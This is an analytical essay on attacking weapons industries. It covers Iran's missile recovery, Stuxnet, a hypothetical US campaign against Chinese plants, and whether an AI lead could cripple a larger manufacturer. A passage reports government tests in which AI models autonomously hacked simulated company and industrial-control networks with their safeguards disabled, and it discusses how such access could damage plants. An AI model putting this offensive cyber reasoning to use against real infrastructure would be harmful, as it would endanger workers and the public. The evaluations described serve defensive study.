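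China can supply most of the machine tools. Chinese models are less accurate than the best Japanese, Taiwanese and European ones, but adequate for most of what Iran makes. They often contain a controller from the Japanese firm Fanuc or the German firm Siemens, which together supply roughly 70–85% of such machines worldwide with their controllers. CSIS sees this reliance on foreign controllers as an opportunity to restrict supply. European and Japanese export rules generally stop applying once a controller reaches its first foreign buyer, so a Chinese manufacturer can install it in a machine and sell the machine to Iran.

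Before the war, many goods reached Iran through traders in the United Arab Emirates. About 95% of the Emirates' direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were goods made elsewhere. Between February and May 2026, Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates, killing ten civilians. The Emirati government closed its embassy in Tehran and attacked Iranian targets in return, so Iran will probably need other routes for these imports.

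CSIS considers three of them most likely. Pakistan reportedly allowed traders to send foreign goods to Iran through its territory from 25 April. Ships can cross the Caspian Sea from Russia, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan or Azerbaijan, beyond the reach of the US Navy, although American and Israeli strikes disabled dozens of vessels at Iran's port of Bandar Anzali. Iran can also buy more goods directly from China.

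Sellers often do not know who will receive the goods. Croucher describes how Iranian agents use one company to order goods, a second to pay for them, and others to ship and receive them, with false papers about the final user. American sanctions and court records describe purchases of carbon fibre, sensors, propellant ingredients and a machine for making gyroscopes, which missiles use to track their direction. Closing one front company achieves little if another can open in Hong Kong or Dubai.

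The naval blockade makes bomb damage last longer by delaying the imports that Iran needs for repairs. It probably affects bulky goods most, since a few hundred gyroscopes fit in a lorry but solid propellant requires thousands of tons of chemicals. Iran can convert sodium perchlorate into ammonium perchlorate, which makes up about 70% of a typical solid propellant by weight. The 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate that arrived in September 2025 would make about 2,700 tons of propellant. If each missile held four tons, that would be enough for almost 700 missiles, or seven months' production at the prewar rate. Stopping one such cargo might make many strikes on factories unnecessary.

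Cohen and Bertrand's sources thought the blockade had probably reduced deliveries of Chinese missile components. Sunken warships also obstruct several Iranian ports, and Iran needs cranes, pumps and lifting bags to clear them before it can unload heavy cargo there normally. But the blockade leaves the land route through Pakistan open, and it also has drawbacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reports that attackers struck at least ten ships in one week in October near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had stepped up its attacks on shipping.

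In Japan in 1945, American bombers often destroyed factories that the blockade had already deprived of materials. In Iran the bombing came first and the blockade now slows repairs, so their effects overlap less. A Western official claimed that Russia was sending Iran finished missiles. If so, Iran can replace some of its losses without rebuilding its factories.

### A damaged industry and a surviving arsenal

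The main evidence that the strikes did deep damage is the number and variety of sites attacked. Iran lost specialised machines, research laboratories and domestic suppliers at the same time, and Israel also killed missile scientists. Recovery seems to have been slower than after the June 2025 war. After that war, an Israeli officer described large-scale production within six months. Seven months after the April 2026 ceasefire, Iran was producing at half its earlier rate, even on the higher reading of the November estimate.

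The loss is larger still when compared with what Iran might have built. When Israel attacked in June 2025, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that without interference Iran would have 20,000 missiles able to reach Israel by 2031. Output of 50 missiles a month is almost 80% below the Israeli estimate of 240. But Iran was never shown to have produced missiles at that rate, and this baseline has the same weakness as Germany's wartime production targets. Rubio's figure of 100 a month is a safer comparison, although it too was a round number from an official making the case for war.

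Yet American intelligence thought Iran was also making 50 missiles a month in June 2025. If both estimates are right and cover the same types of missile, two wars had only returned production to its June 2025 level.

The threat Iran poses to its enemies has recovered more than its industry has, mainly because so many weapons survived. Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles in the first six days of the 2026 war, or more than 80 a day. At that pace, it would use up a month's production at the November rate in less than a day. But Iran could draw on an arsenal of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and a year of production would add at most 600.

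The factory strikes may still have reduced Iranian attacks before any shortage began. Ballistic missile launches fell by 86% in the first days of the war, apparently mostly because aircraft were hunting launchers and striking commanders and bases. Taleblu thinks Iran also held missiles back because it feared it could not replace them. If he is right, bombing factories can affect a short war by changing the enemy's expectations, but his explanation depends on what Iranian commanders were thinking.

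On present evidence, "years" is too long an estimate for Iran to recover its ability to assemble missiles and launch drones, but "months" is too short for it to make every part of a modern missile again. The claim that Iran could no longer build missiles at all was wrong by September at the latest. It is still unclear how soon Iran can make the parts in quantity, and neither American nor Iranian officials are neutral sources.

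Production figures from 2027 will help to show whether Iran was building missiles from stockpiled parts or new ones. If it had parts for 500 missiles in September 2026, they would last until about July 2027 at 50 a month. A sharp fall in output around then would suggest that Iran had been relying on its stocks, while steady or rising output would suggest that new parts were arriving. But if it had parts for 2,000, they would last more than three years, so steady output in 2027 would be little evidence of new supplies.

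Evidence about individual parts would be more useful. Repaired mixing and casting buildings at Khojir, Parchin and Shahroud, large deliveries of perchlorate, and tests of newly made motors would all point to a real recovery. So would fragments of fired missiles whose motors and guidance systems carried manufacturing dates after April 2026. New designs would also be a good sign, but only if Iran fired them in large numbers. According to Critical Threats' *Iran Update, December 7, 2026* (2026), the Revolutionary Guard, which controls most of Iran's missiles, claimed in early December to have cruise missiles that could share targeting data in flight. That claim alone doesn't show that Iran can manufacture them.

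## Cyberattack and sabotage: from Stuxnet to AI hackers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with a computer program long before their aircraft bombed Iran's missile factories. Security researchers discovered the program in 2010 and named it Stuxnet. The plant did not make weapons, but the attack is the best-documented case of industrial sabotage by computer, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly counted the plant's machines and recorded its output.

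### The broken centrifuges at Natanz

Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, fast and delicate machines that separate out the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Natanz ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The plant's managers blamed human error, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). President George W. Bush had wanted an alternative to supporting an Israeli air strike or relying on diplomacy, and American and Israeli agencies spent years planning and simulating the operation.

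Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates from inspectors' reports that Iran removed about 1,000 of them, or more than a tenth, around the end of that year. Up to 10% normally failed each year, so Iran lost more than a normal year's worth within a few months. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made centrifuges. Later reporting, based partly on interviews with American officials, made the link to Stuxnet much firmer.

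Output nevertheless rose. The figures below come from Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, who calculated them from the inspectors' data.

| Period | Enriched uranium per month |
|---|---|
| August–October 2009 | 57 kg |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 78 kg |
| February–April 2010 | 81 kg |
| May–early August 2010 | 80 kg |
| August–October 2010 | 91 kg |

Iran's monthly output of enriched uranium grew by 60% in a year. The number of working cascades fell from 30 in May 2009 to 24 in November and stayed at 23 or 24 for most of 2010, but Iran got about 75% more enrichment out of each centrifuge. It also had spares, and hundreds of new machines soon arrived at the plant, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

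### The dispute over the delay

Albright and his colleagues concluded in a February 2011 update, summarised in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement centrifuges. They accepted that it had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. By contrast, Kaspersky, a computer security firm, suggested that Stuxnet might have set back an Iranian bomb by five years or more.

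Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, rejected such claims in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013), calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She conceded that output might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, but saw no setback in the inspectors' figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she thought the attack might even have helped Iran, which learned to protect its plants better while foreign governments believed its programme was in trouble.

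Both sides accept the same output figures and disagree mainly about what Iran would have produced without the attack. The same problem arises with German aircraft production. In mid-2010, 24 working cascades produced about 80 kg a month, or 3.3 kg each. At that rate, six more would have added 20 kg a month, or 200 kg over the ten months before Iran brought most of them back, equal to two and a half months' production. This rough estimate is too high if other faults had stopped some of those cascades, and too low if Iran would also have expanded the plant.

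Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, similarly puts the delay at less than three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. She argues that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. The delay did not last. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

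### Power cuts in Ukraine and stoppages elsewhere

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, which blamed Russia. Power returned within about six hours because engineers went to the substations and operated the switches by hand, but the companies' control centres were still not fully working two months later. In December 2016 a second attack, on a substation near Kyiv, cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos later argued that the hackers had also meant to cause lasting damage to equipment but had failed.

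Russia has since attacked the Ukrainian grid mainly with missiles and drones. It could also hack the grid, but it evidently did not expect hacking alone to keep the power off.

Attacks on office computers have had very different effects on production. In 2012 malware erased data from about 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but oil production continued because separate systems controlled the wells. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The company had shut down its systems to contain the intrusion and could not run its factories without them. Five weeks of production is almost a tenth of a year's output, a larger loss than many of Ukraine's drone strikes have caused at weapons plants. But the machines were intact, so production could resume once the computers worked again.

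### Skill, secrecy and verification

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used Stuxnet to dispute the idea that hacking helps weak states against strong ones. He argued that turning a computer flaw into a weapon that damages machinery is complicated enough to slightly favour states that are already powerful. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what the intelligence agencies had already spent on people and equipment.

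Secrecy also limited the damage. In an exchange with the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello, who thought hacking was transforming international security, Lindsay pointed out that Stuxnet's designers had chosen to reduce the plant's efficiency rather than wreck it, apparently because they feared that a sudden disaster would reveal the program. Once researchers found it, Iran received their analysis and the software repairs for free (Lindsay and Kello, *A Cyber Disagreement*). A hacker may then have to find a new way in, while an attacker who bombs a refinery can send the same type of drone the next week.

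Attackers also struggle to tell how much damage they have done. Even with inspectors inside Natanz, Albright and colleagues could not establish how many centrifuges Stuxnet had broken, because Iran may have replaced some of the broken ones before anyone counted them. A missile factory has no foreign inspectors, and damage to its machines may not show in a satellite image. Its operators can also pretend that a failed attack succeeded.

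Lennart Maschmeyer, another security scholar, describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where a hacker who improves one usually gives up some of the others. Stuxnet took years to prepare and still spread to computers far beyond Iran. Jason Healey replies that hackers can attack many systems at once, that repeated attacks add up, and that the record looks mild partly because states "haven't been willing to play for higher stakes". Aanonsen sets out both arguments. Healey's point is fair, because a short list of cautious peacetime operations may not show the limit of what is possible, and a state in a major war would care less about being caught.

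### AI hackers in 2026

Slayton found that skilled labour, rather than technology, made up most of the cost of an attack like Stuxnet. AI now does much of that labour. On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published Zero Energy, a report on a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attacked the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The network had stronger security than earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

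In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

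Other tests also found rapid progress. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier test that was closer to attacking a factory, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

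These results weaken two of Lindsay's points. The skill needed to enter a network is no longer rare, and preparation that took a team months may take a model hours. A model that can find new weaknesses by itself can try again after the defender has closed the old ones. But secrecy and verification are as difficult as before, and nobody has shown that AI can reliably cause lasting damage to real factories.

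### From a network to a broken plant

An intruder in a company's office network can steal files, erase data and perhaps stop the firm from taking orders. To cause physical damage, the intruder also has to reach the systems that run the machinery, understand the process well enough to harm it, and get past safety devices that may work independently of those systems. The damage lasts only if the plant lacks spare parts or cannot replace the damaged machines quickly.

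Slayton stresses how much an attacker must know about a plant. Engineers pass on much of this knowledge in person and never write it down, so a hacker cannot steal it from a computer. Stuxnet's planners needed traditional spying as well as code. A capable AI could infer a good deal from stolen drawings, manuals and maintenance records, so her argument is weaker than it was in 2017. But drawings can be out of date, and a guess about a machine's behaviour is hard to check without the machine.

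Plants also differ more than office networks. Companies everywhere use the same few operating systems, but two factories that make the same product may have different machines, controls and safety equipment. Even within Natanz, most of the visible breakage occurred in one of the two main production modules, and Albright and colleagues suggested the other might have escaped because it used different equipment.

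An example with invented numbers shows how much each step matters. Suppose an AI enters the networks of 90% of an industry's plants, reaches the machinery controls in half of those, and in a tenth of that half causes damage that takes six months to repair. It has disabled 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5% of the plants. If all plants are the same size, the industry loses the equivalent of about 1.2 weeks of full production, and idle capacity elsewhere could make up for much of it.

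The attacker might do almost as much by only stopping plants temporarily. If it halted every plant whose controls it had reached, 45% of the industry would stop. In a two-week halt, the industry would lose 0.9 weeks of production, all at once. That could help an army about to attack, and Lindsay accepts that a surprise cyberattack can be useful if force follows immediately. If no military attack followed, the victim would draw on its stocks and restart the plants.

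Both results would be much worse for the defender if the damaged plants included a true bottleneck. An attacker with limited knowledge should therefore study a few plants that are hard to replace, as the planners of Stuxnet did, instead of trying to break thousands. Cheap access to a network makes little difference to that choice, since the expensive work comes after entry.

### The same AI repairs the flaws

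An AI model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software, which can then send a fix to every customer. This was already happening on a large scale in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

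Defenders know their own systems and can search them openly, but they have to fix nearly every serious flaw. Suppose a network has 100 such flaws and the defender repairs each with 99% probability. The chance that none remains is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. An attacker still has to find a remaining flaw and may need several to succeed, so good monitoring and separation between systems can protect a network with some flaws left.

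Companies also have to install the fixes. Factories often run the same control equipment for decades and cannot stop a continuous process whenever a fix arrives. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that a record number of fixes had been released by then, without a comparable rise in attacks.

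Two months later the NCSC did report a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Ordinary precautions would therefore still have stopped many of the attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A factory's cheapest protection may be staff who can run the equipment by hand, which worked in Ukraine in 2015. Few chip plants or modern refineries could run that way for long, so they depend more on spare parts, offline copies of their control software, and safety devices that no network can reach.

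## Attacking Chinese industry in a war with the United States

American analysts began to discuss attacks on Chinese arms plants in 2026, while the United States and Israel were still bombing Iran's missile factories, because they doubted that the United States could outlast China in a long war. Unlike Iran, which had weak air defences and no nuclear weapons, China has dense air defences, at least 600 nuclear warheads and the largest manufacturing industry in the world.

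### The production gap

In the mid-2020s China accounted for about 28% of world manufacturing by value and the United States for about 17%. The gap is much wider in some industries. In 2023 US naval intelligence estimated that Chinese shipyards could build about 23 million tons of ships a year and American yards less than 100,000 tons. Most of that capacity is for merchant ships, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the gap in warships. Chinese firms also make at least 70% of the world's small commercial drones, by common estimates.

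China does not publish its missile production. According to a report described by Asia Times, China could raise its output of some munitions by 150–250% within six to eight months of mobilising, partly by converting civilian factories. The table applies the parity formula, 1 − 1/R, to these figures.

| What is compared | China's output as a multiple of America's | Chinese loss needed for parity |
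|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing, by value | 1.65 | 39% |
| Munitions, if the two start level and only China mobilises | 2.5–3.5 | 60–71% |
| Small drones, if China makes 3 million for every 300,000 American ones | 10 | 90% |
| Shipbuilding capacity, by tonnage | 230 | 99.6% |

The drone row is only an illustration, because the Chinese figure is invented. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme aims to buy 300,000 short-range drones.

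The Allied attack on German aviation petrol, one of the most effective campaigns on record, cut output by 97%. Bombing could not realistically reduce Chinese shipbuilding to the American level, and probably could not do so for small drones either. A more plausible aim would be to limit Chinese output of a few weapons that American forces find hard to stop, such as long-range missiles.

China's lead is also larger in what it could produce than in the arms it was making a few years ago. In *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Weinbaum, O'Connell and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that China's big defence firms earned $95 billion in revenue and America's earned $277 billion. Lower Chinese prices probably explain part of the difference. But Chinese spending on military equipment more than doubled between 2010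 and 2017. According to *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), American deterrence has weakened mainly because American industry cannot make advanced weapons in quantity.

### The case for attacking production

On 1 April 2026, a week before the ceasefire with Iran, Hacker and colleagues made the fullest case for attacking Chinese industry. They argue that since 1991 the United States has tried to win wars by quickly destroying the enemy's forces in the field with precision weapons. This approach suited enemies such as Iraq, which imported most of its arms and so had few weapons factories to attack.

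Cheap drones and missiles make that approach much less effective, because an enemy can lose many of them and keep fighting, and its factories soon replace them. Attackers have to find each launcher or hidden store, and defenders have to use scarce interceptors against whatever is launched. The usual American answer is to build more weapons, and President Trump has announced that manufacturers will quadruple production of the most advanced types. Hacker and colleagues call this response one-sided, because the United States could also reduce what its enemy builds.

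Factories are easier to find than mobile launchers. China mixes civilian and military manufacturing, but many of its aerospace and defence plants are separate, well-known sites that would be harder to repair or replace than a runway. Even the threat of attack could force China to spend more on protecting them.

According to *Beyond Precision*, an earlier work by one of the three analysts (Hacker 2023), keeping Chinese air bases closed could require new attacks every four to eight hours. If repairs took eight hours for a runway and two months for a factory, the damage to the factory would last 180 times as long. But closing the runway would help American forces at once, while damaging the factory would affect the front only after China had used up its stocks.

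Seven months later, Iran was reportedly making missiles at up to half its prewar rate, which weakens the analysts' main precedent. They could not yet have known this, and they openly acknowledged the obstacles in China.

### Air defences, distance and competing demands

China has more than 600 mobile launchers for long-range anti-aircraft missiles. In 1999 American aircraft fired over 1,000 radar-seeking missiles at Serbian air defences, which had about 40 such launchers, and destroyed three of the launchers. Hacker cites estimates that a system like the Russian-designed S-300 has a 40–85% chance of shooting down a cruise missile. He expects factories to have fewer short-range defences of their own than military bases, but China could add more after the first attacks, as Russia has.

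Many plants are also far inland. Chengdu, where China builds its J-20 stealth fighter, is about 2,400 km from the American air base on Okinawa. Guam is about 3,000 km from Shanghai. Chinese strikes could reach 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (2,800–3,700 km) from China, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), so American bases on both islands would be in danger.

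Attacking industry would also require many of the same missiles as defending Taiwan. In one set of wargames that Hacker cites, American forces usually fired about 5,000 long-range missiles in the first three to four weeks of a war over the island. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* reports that they used up some types within a week. Hacker and colleagues suggest attacking industry later, giving some tasks to allies, or reserving cheaper new weapons for one of the two campaigns.

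The United States would need permission to bomb the Chinese mainland from bases in Japan or the Philippines, and these allies might refuse because they would risk retaliation. Hacker and colleagues think some governments might protest publicly but quietly allow the attacks. They note that Gulf states under Iranian fire urged the United States to finish its campaign. Still, China could do much more damage to Japan than Iran did to the Gulf states, so planners could not count on the same response.

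### Finding the right suppliers

Final assembly plants are easy to identify, but the most valuable target may be a little-known supplier. As of 2021, eight state-owned groups with thousands of subsidiaries made up the core of China's arms industry. Weinbaum and colleagues found the system hard for outsiders to understand and judged that, in some areas, even the Chinese government did not know clearly what its firms and suppliers were doing. They also could not find out how large China's stockpiles of raw materials were or how fast its factories used them. Without these figures, an attacker cannot tell whether a shortage would reach the front in a month or in three years.

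China may also have few bottlenecks to attack. *Chapter 4*, an assessment by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concludes that China deliberately made its munitions system redundant and dispersed. The large state-owned groups that make arms also have civilian plants, and about 70% of their sales in 2019 were not arms. Some of these plants could probably switch to military work, though many would need new tools.

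The RAND study did find weaknesses. China depended on imported chips, computer-controlled machine tools and precision measuring instruments. Chips were its largest import, ahead of fuel and ore. Between 2015 and 2019, China's reliance on imports grew in 28 of the 30 largest categories of electrical machinery, despite government efforts to reduce it. It also relied on Russia, Ukraine and, to some extent, France for aircraft and naval engines.

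Raw materials offered an attacker fewer opportunities. Of 37 defence-related materials with geographically concentrated production, 18 came mainly from China and 14 from countries with strong ties to China. Only five came mainly from the United States, Canada or Australia.

The RAND team finished its research in October 2021, and China has since made more advanced chips of its own. But the country has continued to seek Russian aircraft engine technology, which Russia has been reluctant to provide, according to the Department of War.

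Export controls are a better way than bombing to exploit China's dependence on imports, because several of the supplying countries are American allies. The two would also reinforce each other, since a damaged plant would take longer to reopen if Japan and Germany had stopped selling it machine tools. However, China makes many of its own machine tools, and Iran found Chinese machines adequate for most missile work.

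### How many weapons it would take

Hacker listed 173 targets for a campaign against China's ability to sustain a long war: 15 aerospace factories, 15 military shipyards, 25 research centres, four satellite launch centres, 55 crude oil terminals and 59 refineries. He estimated that attackers would have to hit at least 6,400 points with 1,000-pound warheads, an average of 37 per site.

His calculation requires a 90% chance of hitting each point at least once. If defences stop 10% of the weapons, one weapon per point is enough. If they stop half, three weapons per point give only an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³), so the attacker needs four. The total therefore rises from 6,400 weapons to about 26,000. Even this assumes that no weapon malfunctions or misses.

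These totals also cover only one attack on each site. Hacker expected that few industrial targets would need another attack soon, but Leuna restarted within days of some raids in 1944, and Russian refineries have usually repaired their distillation units within weeks.

With repeat attacks included, the estimated average number of weapons needed for a year is the number of plants times the hits needed per plant times the number of attacks in the year, divided by the share of weapons that get through. This estimate does not include Hacker's 90% requirement.

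| Assumption | Small campaign | Medium campaign | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants attacked | 50 | 100 | 173 |
| Hits needed per plant in each attack | 20 | 37 | 37 |
| Share of weapons that get through | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacks on each plant in a year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Weapons needed in a year** | **2,700** | **29,600** | **76,800** |

The 173 plants and 37 hits come from Hacker's list, and the shares of weapons that get through match two of his interception rates. All other assumptions are invented. The small campaign assumes that planners know which 50 plants matter most and which parts of each to hit.

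The United States had far too few missiles for the medium campaign. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran (John 2026, *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*). CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that this was about a third of its stock, which implies that roughly 2,000 remained. The United States also used about a third of its JASSMs, which are cruise missiles launched from aircraft. It had bought 3,243 of these between 2010 and 2021 and more since. Assuming it had 4,500 before the war, about 3,000 remained.

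Those 5,000 missiles could supply the small campaign, which would use more than half of them. The medium campaign would need about six times the whole stock in a year.

Production is rising from a low base. The US Navy had bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles (Small Wars Journal, *Part 4*, 2026), and in August it signed a $22.9 billion Tomahawk production contract (Hill, *US expands Tomahawk production with $23bn contract*, 2026). But a Tomahawk or JASSM takes about three years to make. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, CSIS expects the JASSM stock to recover within about a year and the Tomahawk stock in three years or more. Even if the United States made 5,000 long-range missiles a year, the medium campaign would use them six times as fast as they were made.

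Cheap drones would be easier to buy in quantity. The American LUCAS, modelled on the Iranian Shahed, costs $35,000, so 100,000 would cost $3.5 billion. It carries a payload of 50–150 kg about 2,000 km, according to Doshi and colleagues. That range is too short to reach China from Guam, or Chengdu from Okinawa. Ukraine's experience suggests that such small warheads would be useful against refineries but do little damage to machine tools.

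The United States has plenty of guided bombs, but aircraft have to fly close to their targets to drop them. The medium campaign requires 14,800 hits. A B-2 stealth bomber carries 16 bombs of 2,000 pounds, so even if every bomb hit, the campaign would take 925 sorties. At a loss rate of 2% per sortie, the United States would lose about 18 bombers, nearly the entire fleet of 19. The new B-21 bomber will add to this force only gradually.

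The small campaign is therefore the only one of the three that looks feasible soon. It could do great harm if the 50 plants it targets were bottlenecks, but very little if China had spare capacity elsewhere.

### The risk of nuclear escalation

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A large attack on its industry would put China under severe pressure to break that promise, even if the attackers avoided every nuclear site they knew of.

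To reach plants deep inland, American forces would probably have to disable radars, communications and command posts, some of which may also serve China's nuclear forces. Hacker warns that Beijing might see attacks on them as an attempt to kill its leaders or destroy its nuclear deterrent. Attacks on some of the factories could cause the same fear, because the state firms that make conventional ballistic missiles also make nuclear ones. B-2 bombers can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, so Chinese commanders could not be sure which kind was coming. If they thought they were about to lose their nuclear weapons, they might use some first.

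China's leaders might also use a nuclear weapon to frighten the United States into stopping. They could start with a military target, such as a base on Guam, hoping to avoid an all-out nuclear war. They would be most tempted if the bombing was working and they expected to lose the war or their hold on power, so the danger could grow as the counter-industrial campaign succeeded.

China's growing arsenal has two opposite effects on this risk. If its leaders are confident that enough weapons would survive an attack, they have less reason to use them early, though that confidence could fade if AI made the weapons easier to find. But a secure arsenal might also make them more willing to use one or two, believing that the United States would not dare to retaliate on a large scale.

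Ukraine's attacks on Russia show that strikes on a nuclear power's industry do not automatically lead to nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has hit refineries and weapons plants deep inside Russia, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, even though in November 2024 it had broadened its official conditions for nuclear use to cover large drone and missile attacks across its border.

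Ukraine's attacks on Russia are weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear use in a war between the United States and China. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and cannot destroy Russia's, and it increased its attacks gradually over several years. An American campaign would probably begin with much heavier strikes, and China would have to consider that the United States might attack its nuclear forces next. The absence of nuclear use also does not prove that the risk in Russia was small. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear use in three years would still have been 0.95³, or about 86%.

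### Retaliation against American industry

The United States could not expect its own factories to stay safe. Most Chinese conventional missiles cannot reach the American mainland, so China would probably rely on hacking, sabotage or drones launched from nearby. The Department of War says that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign, "burrowed into" critical American infrastructure. Hacker and colleagues point to repeated drone flights near sensitive American sites. Ukraine showed one possible method when it attacked the Russian bombers with drones that agents had hidden in lorries inside Russia.

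American arms production has bottlenecks. Two shipyards build all the country's nuclear submarines, and the Holston army plant in Tennessee makes most of the military's main high explosives. Several allied industries that could help the United States are within range of Chinese missiles. South Korea and Japan build most of the ships made outside China, and Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

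If each country lost the same amount of production, China's relative lead would grow. China could also reduce American output by refusing to export minerals, though it might do so in any war.

### A distant blockade

The United States could instead try to stop China's imports far from the Chinese coast, for example near the Strait of Malacca. A distant blockade would use few U.S. long-range missiles and keep most of the blockading ships out of reach of Chinese ones. It would not require strikes on the mainland, and the United States could relax it during negotiations.

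Oil is the obvious target. China imports about 11 million barrels of crude a day and produces a little over 4 million. Pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan carry about 1 million of the imports, so a blockade that stopped all seaborne imports would cut off about 10 million. An assumed stockpile of 1.2 billion barrels would cover that loss for 120 days, or about 240 days if rationing cut total use from 15 million barrels a day to 10 million.

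Even then, the army could take what it needed from civilians, as Russia's has. China also mines most of its own coal, has many electric vehicles, and shares land borders with 14 countries, including Russia. Japan was much easier to blockade because it was an island with almost no oil, and the United States still took about three years to make its war production fall.

A blockade would also be difficult to enforce. A tanker could change its destination after passing a checkpoint, and Japan and South Korea receive much of their oil by the same routes. The blockading navies would have to inspect or follow many ships while also fighting near Taiwan. Losing trade with China would damage American and allied industry as well. China could also attack the blockading ships or widen the war before its stocks ran out.

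A blockade is too slow to stop an invasion, but over a year or more it could make other losses harder to replace. It could stop imported machinery from reaching damaged plants, as the blockade of Iran has to some extent.

### Whether to strike the mainland

The argument for striking the mainland is strongest in a long war. If Chinese plants stayed safe while China attacked factories in Taiwan and Japan, the gap in production would grow every month. The United States would also have to keep shooting down newly built missiles. A THAAD interceptor, one of the few weapons that can stop a ballistic missile, takes about three years to make, according to CSIS. Destroying a missile plant could save more interceptors than American factories could build in that time.

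Sceptics reply that the United States needs to defeat an invasion, not match Chinese production. An invasion would depend on ships and aircraft that China could not replace within weeks. thereport.live's *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?* favours wearing down the invasion force while avoiding widespread strikes on command systems that may be linked to China's nuclear weapons. A missile fired at a factory in Chengdu cannot be used to sink a landing ship, and the strike would add to the nuclear risk without immediately helping Taiwan's defenders.

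The sceptics are right about the opening weeks, when American missiles would be scarcest and damage to factories would matter least. The case for limited strikes would be stronger if the invasion failed and China kept fighting. But if the war went as in the wargames, the United States would by then have used up much of its stock of long-range missiles, and most replacements ordered at the start of the war would still be years away.

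## Could a country with an AI lead cripple a larger manufacturer?

Suppressing Chinese industry for a year could take tens of thousands of long-range weapons, far more than the United States has. A large lead in AI might reduce that number. An AI leader, meaning a country whose AI is well ahead of every rival's, could perhaps choose better targets, design cheaper missiles, hack thousands of factories at once and protect itself from retaliation. To cancel the advantage of a rival that manufactures three times as much, it would have to suppress two-thirds of the rival's output for as long as the war lasted.

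### What believers in an AI lead claim

Hardly any writers argue specifically that a country with an AI lead could cripple a larger manufacturer by attacking its factories. Most make the broader claim that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including by force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and very rapid growth in production capacity among the ways the leader might gain this advantage.

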